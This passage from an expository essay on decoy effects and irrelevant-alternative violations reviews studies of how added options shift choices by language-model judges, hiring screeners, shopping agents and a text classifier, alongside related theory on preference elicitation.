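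To treat the shift as an error, the designer needs to know which judgement is right. This is easy in the peanut example, because the shopper would have changed her mind if she had noticed the cheaper packet. It is harder when people don't have a settled preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests this by secretly swapping annotators' recorded preferences to see whether they notice, and argues that the way developers ask for a preference may partly create it. If so, removing the effect of C would leave a judgement that still depends on how the annotators saw A and B.

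When adding option C changes how often people choose A over B, the cause of the shift matters more than its size. If C is nearly identical to A, it may have split A's supporters without changing anyone's values, and the designer needs a model that represents several kinds of people. If C shows that taking A would be rude, like taking the last apple in the basket, the shift is part of what people want and the reward should include it.

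A robot may need to treat temptation differently in different decisions. A diner might choose a bistro over a steakhouse to avoid craving steak, even though the steakhouse has a better salad. A robot that only orders her dinner can ignore the craving, because she is better off with the salad in either restaurant. But if the robot also chooses the restaurant and has learned to treat her craving as an error, it will take her to the steakhouse for the better salad, and she will enjoy her meal less than she would have at the bistro.

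## Whether language models' choices shift when a rejected option is added

People now use language models to screen job applicants, shop online and judge other models' answers. Adding an option that a model rejects can shift its choice between the others, even though nobody designed it to do so. In 2024, researchers found that decoys influenced two OpenAI models much as they influence people. Later tests found other kinds of sensitivity, though some were hard to distinguish from position effects or chance.

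### How to test for the effect

A tester asks a model to choose between A and B, then among A, B and C. If adding C changes the odds of choosing A over B, the model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If adding C makes the model choose A more often, it also violates regularity, and fixed tastes can't explain that increase.

The order of the options can produce what look like both results. Suppose a model's choice depends only on position, and it is twice as likely to pick the first option as any other. On the list A, B, it picks A twice as often as B. On the list C, A, B, it picks A and B equally often. Adding C has only moved A out of first place, but it looks as if C made A less attractive. Averaging over every order solves this problem, because A and B then come first equally often.

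A model can also give different answers to the same question. If it picks A over B 90% of the time, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The tester therefore needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the menu stays the same.

### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators to compare answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a third answer affects such comparisons. Two Llama 3 models ranked answers A, B and C to a prompt, then ranked A and B again with another answer, D, in place of C. The table shows how often the models reversed their ranking of A and B.

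| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Position can't explain these reversals, because A and B kept their places when D replaced C, but many of them could be due to chance. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often a judge reverses its ranking when given the same three answers twice. If its rankings varied at random, a judge that ranked one of the two answers higher 94% of the time would reverse them in about 11% of cases. The smaller model also gave intransitive rankings in 10.8% of cases, and the larger model did so in 7.6%. A judge that rates two answers almost equally could easily produce both kinds of inconsistency.

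Reversals were more common when the third answer came first, which is harder to explain by chance. One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so the third answer can affect how they process A and B only if it comes before them.

A judge that scores each answer separately can't respond to the other answers, because they aren't in its input. Separate scoring was also more stable in a test that altered an existing answer without adding a new one. When researchers made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, about 35% of pairwise judgements flipped, compared with 9% of judgements based on separate scores.

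### Decoy candidates for a job

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as recruiters for six jobs. The candidates for a nursing job had these qualifications:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

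The target is better than the decoy on both qualifications, while the competitor is better than the decoy on only one. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important, so the target and the competitor should be tied. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over the orders in which the candidates were listed. For GPT-4 they drew 600 answers with the decoy present, and for GPT-3.5 they read the probabilities directly from the model.

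The decoy raised the target's probability of getting the job in all six occupations with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, the increase was larger on average and statistically significant in every occupation except mechanical engineering, where an effect did appear when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Because the target's own share rose, these results violate regularity as well as IIA.

The effect depended on the decoy's position, as it does in people. A candidate worse than both of the others had little influence. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender, which the prompt indicated with "his" or "her". GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average.

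Valkanova and Yordanov then added a warning that explained the attraction effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it. The warning didn't significantly reduce the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other jobs. Four descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

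An applicant could exploit the effect by sending a second, slightly worse CV under another name. But the candidates in the experiment had only two qualifications each, and real CVs are much harder to compare. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the results don't show whether reasoning first would have reduced the effect.

### Shopping agents and the order of products

Two 2025 studies of shopping agents found position effects large enough to hide a decoy effect or be mistaken for one, but neither study compared choices among the same products with and without an extra product.

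Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a page with eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels over more than 3,700 choices per model. All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner.

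Their estimates for GPT-4.1 show how an extra product could mislead a tester. If the products were identical, the model would favour the one at the top left over its neighbour by about 3 to 1. Inserting any new product at the top left would move both one place to the right, where the odds between them would be almost even. The new product would then seem to have removed most of the first one's advantage.

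Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove its effect on their choices, and neither did giving them a plain list of product data instead of a web page. The effect could also change with an update. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row in Google's preview version to favouring the top row in the official release. Allouah and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so their estimates couldn't have revealed a decoy effect.

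In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues ran over 80,000 trials in which 17 models mostly chose between two products in a simulated online shop. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. Among thirty people given similar choices, the difference was only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

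Position often mattered more when the products were otherwise equal. Viewing a product first had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in the original pairs, but it lowered that product's chance of being chosen by 47 points when both products had the same rating and price. The corresponding effects for GPT-5 and o3 were about 5 and 4 points, and neither was significant. Decoy experiments usually make the two main options about equally good, so for some models they create the conditions in which position matters most.

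### A test with repeated runs

The most careful of these tests is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju. It tests Jev, a model that assigns a text to one of several categories and returns a probability for each. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Most of the texts were customer requests or news stories. For each text, A was the correct category and B was the wrong category to which the model gave the highest probability.

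They ran the menus more than once and in different orders. Two runs usually differed a little even when nothing had changed. To separate the effect of a new category from this noise, they squared the change in the log-odds of A over B and subtracted the average squared difference between repeated runs. For the 573 closely contested customer requests, the table gives the typical size (root mean square) of what remains, along with the average change. A positive average means the change favoured the correct category.

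| Added category | Typical size of the shift | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Similar to the correct category | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong category | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong category | 0.43–0.52 | +0.37 |

A shift of 0.2 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and one of 0.5 by about 1.6. Noise alone produced typical shifts of 0.15 to 0.17. The unrelated category moved the odds even though it received at most 0.1% of the probability. The direction varied between texts, so the average effect was small.

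The new category took probability mainly from the wrong category it resembled. This is the opposite of an attraction effect, which would have made that wrong category more popular. Adding the paraphrase produced roughly the same pattern as the red and blue buses. The correct category's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas under IIA it would have fallen to about 49%.

Longer menus had larger effects. With 255 categories, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift was about 1, which changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. Accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

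Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated the dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category, but the model then chose the right category 8.7 percentage points less often. Added options also had almost no effect on a different model that scores categories independently. On contested texts, however, that model's accuracy fell from 74.7% with two categories to 57.8% with 255, while Jev's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. Comparing options may therefore help a model choose well, as it helped Chen and colleagues' agent, whose arithmetic was unreliable.

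### Larger models and explicit reasoning

The evidence on model size is mixed. The larger Llama judge reversed its choices less often than the smaller one, but the decoy effect in hiring was larger on average for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested a related effect, whether changing the reason for a purchase changes what models choose from the same menu. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure or quality as when it suggested a practical purchase.

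Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to these cues, and reasoning before answering sometimes made models more sensitive. This makes it doubtful that scale or reasoning alone would remove a decoy effect. However, telling a model why someone is shopping differs from adding an option that it then rejects. The shopper's purpose may also be a good reason to choose differently, since a person buying a treat may want higher quality.

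### An adviser that misreads the menu

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) explore another way a model's recommendations could depend on the menu. Their AI adviser has a fixed ranking of the options but may misunderstand which ones are available. Someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization might get one from a political science journal, because the adviser defines economics more broadly than they do.

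When the real menu is S, the adviser sees a menu I(S), which may omit some available options and include unavailable ones. It recommends the highest-ranked option in I(S). The theory assumes only that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the menu the adviser sees, so if S is a subset of T, then I(S) is a subset of I(T).

Suppose the adviser recommends salad from {salad, soup} but soup from {salad, soup, steak}. It saw salad on the short menu, so it must also have seen salad on the long one. Since it recommended soup from the long menu, it ranks soup above salad and must have overlooked soup on the short menu. Kops and Tsakas prove that a fixed ranking and a misreading of this kind can explain an adviser's recommendations exactly when the rankings inferred this way never form a cycle.

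Suppose the adviser also recommends soup when soup is the only dish. Then it must see soup on every longer menu that includes it, so its choice of salad from {salad, soup} means it ranks salad above soup. This contradicts its recommendation from the long menu, so no misreading that satisfies the assumption can explain all three recommendations.

The same reasoning applies to any adviser that recommends only available options. It must recommend the only option on any one-option menu, so it sees every available option on longer menus too. Its recommendations therefore follow a single ranking and satisfy contraction consistency.

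Kops and Tsakas also consider a stricter assumption, under which I(S) is part of I(T) only if S is part of T. The adviser's only possible mistake is then to mix up the options consistently, for example by treating salad as soup, soup as steak and steak as salad. Its recommendations would be consistent but could include dishes that the restaurant doesn't serve. A user who knew its recommendation for every menu could work out both the mix-up and the ranking, and check whether the ranking matched her own.

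This theory can't easily explain the decoy effect in hiring, because the models had to choose from the listed candidates. Rankings that varied at random between runs couldn't explain it either, because the effect violates regularity.

### What could cause the shifts

The hiring models may have learned the attraction effect from the human writing they were trained on. Valkanova and Yordanov cite earlier work suggesting that further training on instructions and human preferences affects how strongly a model responds to decoys. The prompts also described the candidates mostly with numbers, the format in which decoys influence people most reliably.

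However, models may make choices similar to people's for different reasons. Sun and colleagues tested a theory in which a cue that suggests pleasure makes people care less about price and more about quality. The models' choices shifted in the expected direction, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes.

Inference from the menu is a weaker explanation for the hiring results, because the prompt already gave each candidate's experience and the importance of each qualification. At most, a model could infer from the decoy that experience in patient care is easier to find than experience in clinical decision-making, which would be a reason to prefer the competitor.

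Inference is a more plausible explanation for some of Jev's shifts. If a bank's list includes both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", each category probably covers less than it would alone. An unrelated news topic gives no such information about a banking request. The effect of adding one was too consistent across repeated runs to be noise, but it had little common direction, so it looks like instability in how the model responds to the list.

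None of these results shows that a model is worse off for having rejected something. The tests record only choices, rankings and probabilities, which can't reveal the level part of a menu's effect. A test for the level part would at least have to let the model give something up to get a shorter menu, but a model that did so might only be imitating people who avoid temptation.
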